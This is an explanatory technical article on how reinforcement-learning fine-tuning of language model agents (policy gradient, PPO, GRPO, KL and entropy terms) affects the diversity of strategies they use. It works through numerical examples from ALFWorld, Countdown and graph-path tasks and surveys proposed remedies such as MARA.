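# Reward-maximising fine-tuning and policy diversity in language model agents

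## What is reward-maximising fine-tuning, and what is policy diversity?

A language model agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, reading the results and acting again. Developers usually start with a pretrained model and train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a rule gives each attempt a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Reward-maximising fine-tuning is training of this kind that aims to maximise the expected total score. Policy diversity is how widely the trained model spreads its attempts over different ways of doing the same task.

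ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores. In one task, "Put a spraybottle in cabinet", the agent has to find a bottle, carry it to the cabinet, open the door and put the bottle inside. In *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a trained agent on this task eight times, and it succeeded every time. In seven attempts it went to the countertop, then the dresser, then the cabinet, and in the eighth it went to the toilet instead of the dresser. A second agent, trained with a bonus for varied routes, also succeeded all eight times. It went straight to the toilet three times, checked the countertop before the toilet four times, and took the dresser route once.

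Each of these attempts is a trajectory, or rollout, which consists of everything the model wrote, every action it took and every observation it got back. The policy is the rule that produced them. Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and an action such as "go to dresser" is a short string of tokens. A strategy is a group of trajectories that do the task in essentially the same way, here by the same route. The task reward is 1 if the agent completes the chore and 0 otherwise. The two agents earn the same reward on this task, but the second uses more strategies.

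### From reward to a change in the policy

The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, and the training objective is the average return over everything the policy might do:

J = E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ]

Here r₁ to r_T are the rewards after each of the T steps, and E is an average that weights every trajectory by its probability under the policy. If the only reward is a 1 for success, J is the success rate. Older fine-tuning on human preferences treats the whole response as a single action with a single score. An agent takes many steps and sees only part of its surroundings, so Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, write the objective as a sum over steps. They also include a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that multiplies each reward once for every earlier step, so a faster success is worth more. With γ = 0.95, a success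 on the fifth action is worth about 0.81 and one on the sixth about 0.77, so the direct route to the toilet, which is one action shorter, would be worth slightly more than the others. Without discounting, all three routes are worth the same.

Nobody can compute J exactly, because a policy can produce far too many trajectories. Policy-gradient methods therefore estimate from a sample which way to adjust the model's parameters. With N sampled trajectories, the estimate in Stanford's *Policy Gradients* is

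∇J ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ) · R(τᵢ)

The term π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took at step t of trajectory i, given the situation it faced. The gradient of the logarithm of this probability is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The formula weights each action's gradient by the return R of the whole trajectory and averages the results. The logarithm appears because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which lets us estimate an average over all trajectories by sampling. The rules of the household simulator do not appear in the formula because they do not depend on the model's parameters.

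In practice, one subtracts a baseline from R, usually the policy's average return. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy. The difference, called the advantage, is how much better a trajectory or action did than the policy's average. Actions from worse-than-average trajectories now carry a negative weight, so the update makes them less likely. The estimate is still crude because every action in a trajectory shares one return, whether or not it helped, which is known as the credit assignment problem.

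Repeated updates on the same batch of trajectories can also change a policy so much that they ruin it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO as a remedy. PPO computes the ratio ρ between an action's new and old probability and maximises

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A )

where A is the advantage and "clip" holds the ratio between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, an action that had a probability of 10% and a positive advantage brings no further gain once its probability reaches 12%. If its advantage is negative, the gain stops at 8%. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The unrestricted objective averaged −0.39, dragged down by one task on which it did much worse than random. To estimate A, PPO trains a value function alongside the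 policy, a model that predicts the return to expect from each situation. For language models this is typically a second network as large as the first.

GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, drops the second network. For each task, it samples a group of rollouts from the current policy and scores them. It then subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage, which the basic method assigns to every token in the rollout. A clipped update like PPO's raises the probability of rollouts that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. A KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from its reference model, which is the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

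If three rollouts in a group of eight succeed, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. Each success gets an advantage of 0.625 / 0.484 ≈ +1.29 and each failure gets −0.375 / 0.484 ≈ −0.77, so the eight advantages sum to zero. Implementations differ slightly in how they calculate the standard deviation. *OR Else* (2026), which tests a different loss function for such training, lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate. Dividing by seven instead of eight when averaging the squared deviations gives a standard deviation of 0.518, which shrinks the advantages to +1.21 and −0.72.

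A successful rollout's advantage depends on how rare success is in its group. In a group of eight, a single success gets +2.65, while seven successes get +0.38 each. If all eight succeed, as they did with the spray bottle, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing beyond the KL penalty. The route taken doesn't affect the advantage, so if two rollouts succeed by way of the dresser and one by way of the toilet, all three get +1.29.

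In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called the verifier checks the result and usually returns 1 or 0. In mathematics, it typically compares only the final answer with the correct one, so a right answer reached through a faulty derivation earns full reward. This matters when counting strategies, so *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) distinguishes passing the verifier from reasoning validly.

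### The test environments

Much of the evidence on agents and reasoning models comes from four environments, including ALFWorld and WebShop. In ALFWorld, the agent receives a household goal and a text description of its surroundings, then replies with text actions until it finishes the chore or runs out of steps. WebShop is a simulated shopping site where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a written request.

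Sokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes across a grid onto target squares. The agent cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Countdown is an arithmetic game in which the model gets three or four numbers and a target, and must write an expression that uses each number exactly once and equals the target. If the numbers are 4, 5, 7 and 9 and the target is 24, both 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 are correct. Researchers often use the game to study diversity because a computer can list every solution, which nobody can do for a household chore or an open-ended proof.

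### Measuring policy diversity

Counting strategies requires a rule for when two trajectories use the same strategy. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks where a program can apply the rule. Its benchmark, ModeBench, has five kinds of problem and a verifier that returns both whether an answer is correct and which solution it represents. In Countdown, 4 × 9 and 9 × 4 count as the same solution. Yu and colleagues work with ordinary mathematics problems, where no such program exists, so they group correct derivations by core method and check the grouping against human judgements. In both cases, the count depends on the rule. The first household agent used two strategies if they are distinguished by route, but only one under the broader rule "find the bottle, carry it over, put it away", as did the agent trained for variety.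 When d'Aliberti and colleagues repeated their analysis with coarser rules, most of their results held, but those for short Python programs were more sensitive to the change.

Training software logs token entropy more often than any other diversity measure. Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and log n when n outcomes are equally likely. Token entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged over the positions in the text. It takes little compute and needs no rule for telling strategies apart, but without such a rule it can't distinguish varied strategies from varied wording.

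Suppose one policy always solves the Countdown problem above with 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 but has eight equally likely ways of wording it: "nine times four is 36, then take away 5 and 7", and so on. A second policy uses two different solutions equally often and has a single wording for each. Over complete answers, the first has an entropy of log 8 ≈ 2.08 and the second log 2 ≈ 0.69. By this measure the first policy looks far more varied, though it knows one solution. Yu and colleagues make the distinction exact by splitting the entropy of successful trajectories in two:

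H(trajectory | success) = H(strategy | success) + average H(trajectory | strategy, success)

The split is 0 + 2.08 for the first policy and 0.69 + 0 for the second. Policy diversity here means only the first term on the right, since the second measures variation among versions of one strategy.

Token entropy is also measured over both correct and incorrect attempts. Yu and colleagues trained models of two sizes with six algorithms each and compared correct and incorrect attempts at the same questions. Incorrect attempts had higher token entropy in all twelve trained models, and the difference was statistically significant in ten. Token entropy can therefore fall because a model makes fewer mistakes, even if its range of correct strategies hasn't changed, so a drop in entropy alone is weak evidence that strategies have disappeared.

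Counting results avoids the problem with wording but mixes diversity with accuracy. The best-known count is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability P, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − P)ᵏ, and researchers average this over many tasks. Pass@k helps show which problems a model can still solve, but a policy with one reliable strategy scores as well as a policy with ten. For example, d'Aliberti and colleagues gave 128 graph-colouring problems to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and sampled eight answers to each. These problems ask for a colour for each point so that no two linked points match. All 1,024 answers were correct, but each set of eight contained on average only 1.16 different colourings.

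One can instead count the distinct correct answers among k attempts, as d'Aliberti and colleagues do before explaining why this falls short. The count rises with accuracy as well as diversity, so it can increase even when a policy's successes become less diverse. For example, a hypothetical policy solves a task 10% of the time before training and divides its successes equally among four strategies. After training, it succeeds 90% of the time, but 90% of those successes use one strategy and the rest use a second.

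| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| pass@8 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Expected distinct correct strategies in 8 attempts | 0.73 | 1.53 |
| Chance that two correct attempts use different strategies | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Effective number of successful strategies | 4.0 | 1.4 |

The values in the first three rows rise and those in the last two fall. After training, two of the four strategies have disappeared and a third is rare, but counting only distinct answers would suggest that the policy's range had doubled.

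Solution coverage has a related problem. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) list every valid solution to a Countdown problem, sample 320 attempts, and report the share of listed solutions that appear at least once. Because the list is complete, it reveals solutions the model never produces, which sampling alone cannot do. But a solution that appears once counts as much as one that appears 300 times, and a model that rarely writes a valid answer will score low even if its valid answers are spread evenly across the solutions. In their PPO run, coverage rose from 9.7% to 33.7% over the first 50 steps, while pass@1 rose from 0.1% to 5.1%. The untrained model wrote fewer than 3% of its answers in a valid format, so much of the early rise in coverage reflects the model learning to use that format.

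Agents in a simulated house have no such list, so Fu and colleagues use trajectory descriptors, which turn each trajectory into a row of numbers. Their location descriptor records the share of the agent's moves that went to each place, and diversity is the average distance between the rows of successful attempts. In the spray-bottle case, the usual route splits its moves equally between the countertop, dresser and cabinet, and the one different attempt has the toilet in place of the dresser. The distance between those two rows is √2/3 ≈ 0.47. Only 7 of the 28 possible pairs of attempts differ, so the average distance is 0.118, compared with 0.318 for the agent trained on varied routes.

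A descriptor includes only what its designer chose to record. The location descriptor does not record the order of visits, and pointless detours would raise the score as readily as useful alternatives would. There were no such detours here, because no attempt visited a place twice. Another descriptor counts types of action, such as moving, opening and picking up. The first agent's eight attempts are identical by that measure, so its diversity is zero.

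The effective number of successful strategies comes closest to the definition of policy diversity. Yu and colleagues define it as

N = exp( H(strategy | success) )

with the added condition that the reasoning be valid. Taking the exponential turns entropy back into a count: N = 3 means that the successes are as spread out as if the policy used three strategies equally often. Because the entropy covers successes only, a rise in accuracy does not by itself move N. For the first household agent, with successes split seven to one, N is about 1.46. For the second, split four, three and one, it is about 2.65. d'Aliberti and colleagues use a close relative, one divided by the sum of the squared shares, which gives less weight to rare strategies. It comes to 1.28 and 2.46 for the same two agents.

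These figures can't be calculated when there are no successes, and the pairwise version used by d'Aliberti and colleagues requires at least two correct answers per problem. Training changes which problems meet that condition, so a before-and-after comparison may rest partly on different problems, as d'Aliberti and colleagues acknowledge. Small samples also tend to miss rare strategies. A strategy that a policy uses in 1% of attempts will be missing from about 92% of eight-attempt samples. The count also treats every strategy alike, including one that works but is slow or risky.

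### Varied attempts and varied training tasks

Policy diversity is a property of one policy on one task, under stated sampling settings. The same model's output varies more or less depending on its temperature, a number that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the model samples each token. Fu and colleagues evaluated their agents at a temperature of 0.4 and d'Aliberti and colleagues used 1, so their agents' levels of diversity are not directly comparable.

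The variety of attempts during training is different from the diversity of the finished policy. It describes the trajectories the algorithm learns from, and engineers can increase it without changing the objective, for example by raising the temperature or sampling larger groups. The finished policy may not keep every strategy the agent found, so an agent may discover the toilet route in its first hour of training and rarely take it by the end.

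Training variety is the number of different tasks, environments or interfaces the model practises on. It can vary independently of the other two. For example, an agent trained in a thousand simulated kitchens may still use only one route through each. Papers often use "diversity" for both training variety and the range of strategies an agent uses. A finding that training in more environments helps an agent in a new one does not show whether the agent uses more than one strategy in any of them.

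## Does maximising expected reward by itself push a policy onto few strategies?

Expected reward depends on how often a policy succeeds, not on how it divides its successes among strategies. A policy that always takes one reliable route to the spray bottle scores J = 1, and so does one that alternates between two reliable routes. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) state as a theorem in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that when a verifier gives a reward of 1 or 0, every policy that puts all its probability on correct answers maximises the objective. A policy can therefore reach the maximum without collapsing onto a few strategies. If training narrows it anyway, the cause is how training moves the policy towards the maximum.

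Maximising expected reward leaves a policy free to mix strategies only when they earn exactly the same expected reward. If one route succeeds 95% of the time and another 90%, expected reward is highest when the policy always takes the first. Discounting also favours the shorter of two otherwise equal routes.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google language model, to answer multiple-choice questions under one of two names, each about half the time. "Alice" answered correctly when the question carried the label A and refused when it carried the label B, while "Bob" did the reverse. They then applied reinforcement learning to A-labelled questions only. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on A-labelled questions rose from 40% to 63%. On the same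 questions with the label B, accuracy fell from 40% to zero. Answering as Alice earned more reward on the training questions, so the policy that maximised expected reward used only that strategy. Narrowing is harder to explain when the strategies earn the same reward.

### How the odds between two correct strategies change

The simplest model gives each strategy i a single adjustable number, its logit zᵢ, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

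pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

If strategy i earns an average reward rᵢ, the expected reward is J = Σ pᵢrᵢ. A small increase in zᵢ raises pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers each other probability pₖ at the rate pᵢpₖ. Adding up the effects on J gives

∂J/∂zᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)rᵢ − Σₖ≠ᵢ pᵢpₖrₖ = pᵢ(rᵢ − J)

Gradient flow is an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps and exact averages in place of samples. It moves each logit at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − J). The second factor is the strategy's advantage, aᵢ. The first factor is there because a strategy affects the average only as often as the policy uses it. The logarithm of the odds pᵢ/pⱼ equals zᵢ − zⱼ, so it changes at the rate

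d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

This equation is the central theorem of *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026). Two strategies that always succeed have the same advantage, 1 − J, so the right-hand side becomes (pᵢ − pⱼ)(1 − J). This is positive whenever strategy i is more likely than strategy j, so the more common strategy gains probability relative to the other even though it is no better.

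Suppose a policy uses correct strategy A with probability 0.30 and correct strategy B with probability 0.20, and fails the other half of the time. Then J = 0.5, and the logits of A, B and failure change at rates of +0.15, +0.10 and −0.25. Both correct strategies become more likely relative to failure, but A does so faster.

Two quantities that never change make it possible to follow the example to the end. Barzdukas and colleagues found the first: between strategies with equal rewards, the difference exp(−z_B) − exp(−z_A) stays constant. The reason is that exp(−zᵢ) changes at the rate −aᵢ / Σₖ exp(zₖ), which is the same for every strategy with the same advantage. The second is the sum of all the logits, because the rates pᵢ(rᵢ − J) add up to zero. If each logit starts at the logarithm of its probability, the difference is 1/0.20 − 1/0.30 = 5/3, and the exponential of the sum is 0.30 × 0.20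 × 0.50 = 0.03. Together they tie the odds ω of A over B to the accuracy J:

(ω − 1)³(ω + 1) / ω² = (5/36) · J / (1 − J)

Solving for ω at several levels of accuracy gives the following. Training time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| Accuracy | Probability of A | Probability of B | Odds of A over B | Effective number of successful strategies | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
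| 50% | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.5 | 1.96 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.623 | 0.277 | 2.2 | 1.85 | 9 |
| 99% | 0.819 | 0.171 | 4.8 | 1.58 | 66 |
| 99.9% | 0.927 | 0.072 | 12.8 | 1.30 | 563 |

B becomes more common at first, because training shifts some probability from failure to B. If training stopped at 90% accuracy, the policy would use both strategies more often than it did before training. B's absolute probability falls later, when little failure remains and A can become more common only if B becomes less common.

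### Is collapse exponential and inevitable?

Sinha and colleagues make a stronger claim than the equation supports. They argue that the odds favouring the more likely outcome grow exponentially, that collapse is unavoidable, and that exploration, entropy regularisation and the choice of algorithm do not change this. They base their argument on a feedback loop in which a larger pᵢ increases the signal pᵢaᵢ, which makes pᵢ grow faster still.

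The loop exists, but the argument doesn't account for changes in aᵢ. For two strategies that always succeed, the advantage is 1 − J, which shrinks towards zero as accuracy rises. In the example, the logarithm of the odds grows at a rate of 0.05 at the start, 0.0065 at 99% accuracy and 0.0009 at 99.9%. The odds reach 4.8 by time 66 and 12.8 by time 563. At the initial rate, they would have reached about 40 and more than a trillion.

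An older result supports this. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that this kind of training closes the gap to the best possible reward at a rate of order 1/t, where t is training time. When the failure rate falls as 1/t, the odds in the example eventually grow only as the square root of t.

GRPO moves the policy along the same path faster. It divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, so at 99% accuracy a success gets an advantage of about 0.10 instead of 0.01. This scales the updates for A, B and failure by the same factor, so with exact averages and no clipping or KL penalty, the odds at 99% accuracy are still 4.8. After that, the odds grow in proportion to training time, which is still much slower than exponential growth.

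The abstract of Sinha and colleagues' paper also describes a different law from the one they prove. In the abstract's version, the log-odds between two strategies change with the difference in their rewards, so the odds between two equally rewarded strategies would never change.

Calling collapse "inevitable" is closer to the truth, at least for gradient flow that runs forever. In the example, exp(−z_B) never falls below 5/3, so exp(z_B) never exceeds 0.6, while exp(z_A) grows without limit. The odds of A over B therefore tend to infinity. But an exact tie would last forever, and a near tie lasts a long time. If A starts at 0.251 and B at 0.249, the odds are about 1.04 at 99% accuracy and 1.08 at 99.9%. Sinha and colleagues answer that sampling noise breaks ties immediately in practice. That is reasonable, but it makes noise part of the explanation, whereas they present collapse as happening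 even without noise.

The choice of algorithm matters too. Hedge, also known as exponential weights, is a long-established alternative that multiplies each strategy's probability by exp(ηr), where η is the step size and r the reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A and B both earn 1, so the update multiplies their probabilities by the same number and their odds stay at 1.5. At 99% accuracy, the policy uses A with probability 0.594 and B with probability 0.396. The reward and the highest attainable score are the same as before.

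Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) showed in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* that softmax policy gradient differs from Hedge only in multiplying each logit's update by the action's current probability. They were concerned with games in which the opponent changes its play, where this factor makes an agent slow to take up an action it has almost abandoned. Barzdukas and colleagues note that a natural gradient, which measures step size by the change in the policy's probabilities instead of its parameters, also removes the factor. The likelier strategy therefore gains steadily because expected reward is pursued by ordinary gradient steps on softmax logits, not because of the expected-reward objective alone.

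The same factor can slow a policy's move towards the best strategy. Mei and colleagues compared two runs with three actions, one of which started with a probability of 94%. When the best action started at 5% and the third at 1%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 iterations. When the best action started at 1% and the third at 5%, the policy first moved towards a worse action and took more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it.

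The theorem does not cover entropy regularisation. Sinha and colleagues say that their equation holds with an entropy bonus or a KL penalty as long as the objective remains expected return, but adding either term changes the objective. Lochab and colleagues show that with a small entropy bonus, the best policy is equally likely to give each correct answer. (Their theorem gives wrong answers zero probability, though the exact optimum leaves them a tiny amount.) A KL penalty also moves the optimum, towards the answers that the reference model is more likely to give.

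Still, an entropy bonus may spread probability over moves rather than outcomes, as an experiment by Sinha and colleagues illustrates. They trained an agent to move across a grid with two equally rewarded end points, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. Trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus, the agent reached both end points early on, but by the end of training nearly 100% of its attempts went to the first. Rewarding varied moves does little to prevent this, because a policy that used all 42 paths equally often would already reach the first end point 83% of the time. The further rise to nearly 100% is consistent with the feedback loop they describe. They propose to cancel that loop by dividing each reward by the frequency of its outcome.

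A language model has no separate logit for each strategy, which limits the whole analysis. It reaches a strategy through many trajectories, and the probability of each is the product of its token probabilities. Suppose that A's 0.30 consists of ten wordings with probability 0.03 each, that B has a single wording with probability 0.20, and that every wording has its own logit. The logit of each A wording then rises at a rate of 0.015, and that of the B wording at 0.10. The odds of A over B start to fall, although A is the more likely strategy. In a real network the wordings share parameters, so a success with one also makes similar ones more likely, which brings the result closer to that of the simpler model. The equation is therefore a better guide to whether probability will concentrate than to which strategy it will concentrate on.

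### What chance adds

In practice, training estimates the gradient from a few rollouts, and a small sample is usually unbalanced. If a policy uses two correct strategies equally often and all eight sampled attempts succeed, the chance of a four-four split is only 27%. GRPO makes no update when every attempt in a group succeeds, but when some fail, the correct strategy that happens to appear more often is reinforced more in total. The policy is then more likely to sample it in the next group.

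Lochab and colleagues tested this in a setting small enough to observe every probability. Their policy chose among 20 outputs, three of them correct, and each output had its own logit. They trained it with GRPO for 300 updates from three starting points and repeated each run with five random seeds.

| Starting shares of the three correct outputs | Output that became dominant in the five runs |
|---|---|
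| 33%, 33%, 33% | the first in three runs, the second in one, the third in one |
| 41%, 32%, 27% | the first in all five |
| 57%, 29%, 14% | the first in all five |

The policy narrowed in every run, while its accuracy remained high. From the most uneven start, the entropy among correct outputs ended at about 16% of its maximum, or an effective number of 1.2 strategies out of three. From the mildly uneven start, it ended at about 32%, or 1.4 strategies.

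Two other analyses put more weight on chance. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) models GRPO without noise as favouring no correct solution over another, like Hedge. With noise, random differences between batches make the modelled policy drift until it settles on one solution or a small subset. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) likens the effect to genetic drift, in which chance eventually eliminates all but one of several equally fit variants of a gene. It finds that the random fluctuations are inversely proportional to the square root of the group size, so quadrupling the rollouts per task halves them.

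If drift alone decided which output took over, each output's chance of winning would equal its starting share, as in the standard model of genetic drift. B, with 40% of the successes in the earlier example, would win 40% of the time, whereas under gradient flow it always loses. The runs from equal shares are consistent with either explanation. In the five runs that began at 41%, 32% and 27%, the first output won every time, which would happen only about 1% of the time under drift alone. Five runs of a toy model are weak evidence, but they suggest that GRPO's gradient also favours the output that is ahead, so when shares start equal, noise creates a gap and the gradient widens it.

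Chance also makes losses hard to reverse. With K rollouts per task, a strategy whose probability is far below 1/K seldom appears in a group, and a strategy that does not appear gets no direct reinforcement. At a probability of 0.1%, a strategy appears in fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight rollouts. It does still appear occasionally, and related strategies may raise its probability through shared parameters, so "very slow to reverse" would be more accurate than "irreversible", the term Lochab and colleagues use.

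To remedy this, they add a penalty for dividing probability unevenly among correct answers, which shifts part of GRPO's reinforcement from common correct rollouts to rare ones. On five mathematics benchmarks, this raised average pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points over GRPO in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Pass@1 fell by two points in the smallest model and hardly changed in the other two.

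### A planning task with many correct paths

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, studied the same question in a multi-step task. They built a random network of 100 points, with one-way connections between some of them, and trained a one-layer transformer to write out a path from a start point to a target. Many pairs of points have several correct paths. They trained the model first on example paths and then with policy gradient, using a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 for anything else. To measure diversity, they sampled 100 attempts for each pair and counted the distinct correct paths.

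Without a KL penalty, policy gradient reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but the number of distinct paths kept falling afterwards until the model produced only one for each pair. Accuracy on pairs outside the training set rose at first, then declined as the number of paths fell.

The policy keeps narrowing after it reaches perfect accuracy, whereas under the gradient flow equation all movement stops once J = 1. This happens because their policy gradient subtracts no baseline, so every correct path receives a reward of 1 and triggers an update, even when the model no longer fails. Suppose the model chooses between two correct next points with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Each time it samples the more likely point, that point's log-odds rise by 0.2η, where η is the step size. Each time it samples the other point, they fall by 1.8η. The model samples the more likely point nine times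 as often, so the average change is zero.

In this setting, noise alone is enough to move the policy away from an even split between strategies, without any systematic push. Wang and colleagues measure the distance from an even split with a KL divergence that is a convex function of the logits. Random changes to the logits that cancel out on average still raise the average of a convex function, so the expected distance can never fall. The result does not carry over directly to GRPO, whose reward-driven updates stop when every rollout in a group succeeds.

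In the same study, Wang and colleagues tried Q-learning, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring. They used the model's logit for each possible next point as the estimate. Two moves that are equally certain to lead to the target have the same value, so training moves their logits toward the same number, even if the model samples one more often. They prove this for a reward of 1 for reaching the target and −1 for every step along a connection that does not exist. With this reward, the logit of every valid next point tends to 1, and the other logits tend to 0 or −1.

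In the experiments, Q-learning with these step-by-step rewards roughly matched policy gradient's accuracy on the training pairs, did better on new pairs and kept more distinct paths. When it received a reward only for a complete valid path, its accuracy fell almost to zero on both sets of pairs. According to the theory, this happens because the logits settle at values that no longer distinguish good next points from bad ones.

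Policy gradient learned only from the final result, while the successful version of Q-learning also learned from whether each step was valid. The experiments therefore cannot show how much of the surviving diversity came from the algorithm and how much from the richer reward. Rewarding valid steps also requires a checker that knows every connection in the network, which few real tasks provide. Even if all valid moves have equal logits, the model may still choose invalid ones. When a valid move's logit is 1 higher than an invalid move's, the valid move is only 2.7 times as likely at a temperature of 1, so the model needs a much lower temperature to avoid mistakes.

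Wang and colleagues also ran both methods on Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks, which they represented as a network of 73 arrangements. They measured how well each model learned which arrangements are one move apart, and the model trained with Q-learning learned nearly all of these connections. They did not report how many different plans either model used.

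## Do KL and entropy terms keep several strategies alive?

When several strategies always succeed, any mix of them maximises expected reward, so the reward alone doesn't determine how often the policy uses each one. Training objectives often add either a KL penalty or an entropy bonus (a reward for spreading probability more widely). Either term makes the best policy unique, and the formula for that policy gives each strategy's share.

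### The best policy under a KL penalty

Let y be a trajectory, R(y) its reward and β the strength of the penalty. The objective is

J_β = E[ R(y) ] − β KL(π‖π_ref), with KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ log π(y) − log π_ref(y) ]

where both averages run over trajectories sampled from the policy π, and π_ref is the reference model. Because R(y) equals β log exp(R(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J_β = −β E[ log π(y) − log( π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) ) ]

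The values π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) do not add up to 1, so divide them by their sum ζ to get a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / ζ

The objective then becomes −β KL(π‖π*) + β log ζ. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Since ζ does not depend on the policy, the objective is highest when π = π*.

Several earlier papers derived this optimum. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use it to compare two trajectories. The sum ζ cancels, which leaves

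π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] · exp( (R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β )

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the odds match the reference model's. A model that used strategy A nine times as often as an equally successful strategy B should still do so after training. Adjusting β changes how much probability goes to failures, but the 9 to 1 ratio stays the same.

Even a small difference in reward can strongly favour one strategy over another. With β = 0.01, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the reference model's odds of choosing the higher-reward strategy over the other by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the factor is about 10⁴³. Discounting can create a reward gap between routes that both succeed. With γ = 0.95, a success on the fifth action is worth about 0.04 more than one on the sixth. If the reference model took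 a five-action and a six-action route equally often, the best policy at β = 0.01 would take the shorter one about 59 times as often.

### Is the target itself collapsed?

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the optimum of the objective is often a collapsed policy, so even an algorithm that solved it perfectly would produce little diversity. This happens either because a small β magnifies small differences in reward, or because the reference model already gives one of several equally rewarded answers a much higher probability than the others.

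Reward differences can make the best policy much narrower than the reference model. When all successes earn the same reward, however, the best policy has exactly the same effective number of successful strategies as the reference model. If a verifier gives only 1 or 0 and the objective includes a KL penalty, the optimum therefore cannot explain why a model loses strategies it used before training.

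A result in Juneja, Nathani and Wang's *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to contradict the idea of a collapsed target. They train one model to insert subtle errors into mathematical solutions and another to detect them, with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus for both. They prove that these terms keep the probability of every action above zero, provided that the reference model gives every action some probability. This is because the formula for π* multiplies a positive number by an exponential, which is always positive.

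The proof is correct, but a probability above zero can be far too small to matter. If two strategies start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the worse one ends up with a probability of about 0.000045 at β = 0.01. It would take roughly 15,000 attempts to have an even chance of seeing it once. The effective number of strategies is 1.0005, so the policy has collapsed for practical purposes.

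An entropy bonus of strength η softens the effect. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy is then proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) · exp( R(y)/(β+η) )

When the KL coefficient β and the entropy coefficient η are both 0.01, reference odds of 9 to 1 between two equally rewarded strategies become 3 to 1. A reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 150, compared with about 22,000 without the entropy bonus. The bonus also makes failures more likely.

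### Changing the rewards to change the target

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. In each batch, it picks as its anchor the successful attempt that the reference model finds most likely. It then gives each successful attempt y the reward

R(anchor) + β log( π_ref(anchor) / π_ref(y) )

This extra reward exactly cancels the reference model's preference. If the reference model makes one answer nine times as likely as the other and β = 0.01, the rarer answer receives a reward of 1.022 instead of 1, and the best policy gives both answers equal probability.

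In the first test, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, had to produce a random integer, 1 or 2, and either answer earned full reward. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up giving only 1s or only 2s. With MARA, many runs gave the two answers about equally often and still earned close to full reward.

The gains were smaller on open-ended requests to a chat model. The average number of functionally distinct answers was 3.88 with RLOO, a close relative of GRPO. It was 4.14 with MARA and the usual KL penalty, and 4.62 with MARA and a different form of the penalty, each with a standard error of about 0.25. Only the increase from 3.88 to 4.62 is clearly larger than the sampling error, and a separate measure of how much the answers differed in meaning did not improve.

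With MARA, a language model that designs drug molecules produced 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules across four comparisons, and the increase was statistically significant in two. The number of structurally distinct groups did not rise overall, and in one comparison it fell from 67 to 59.

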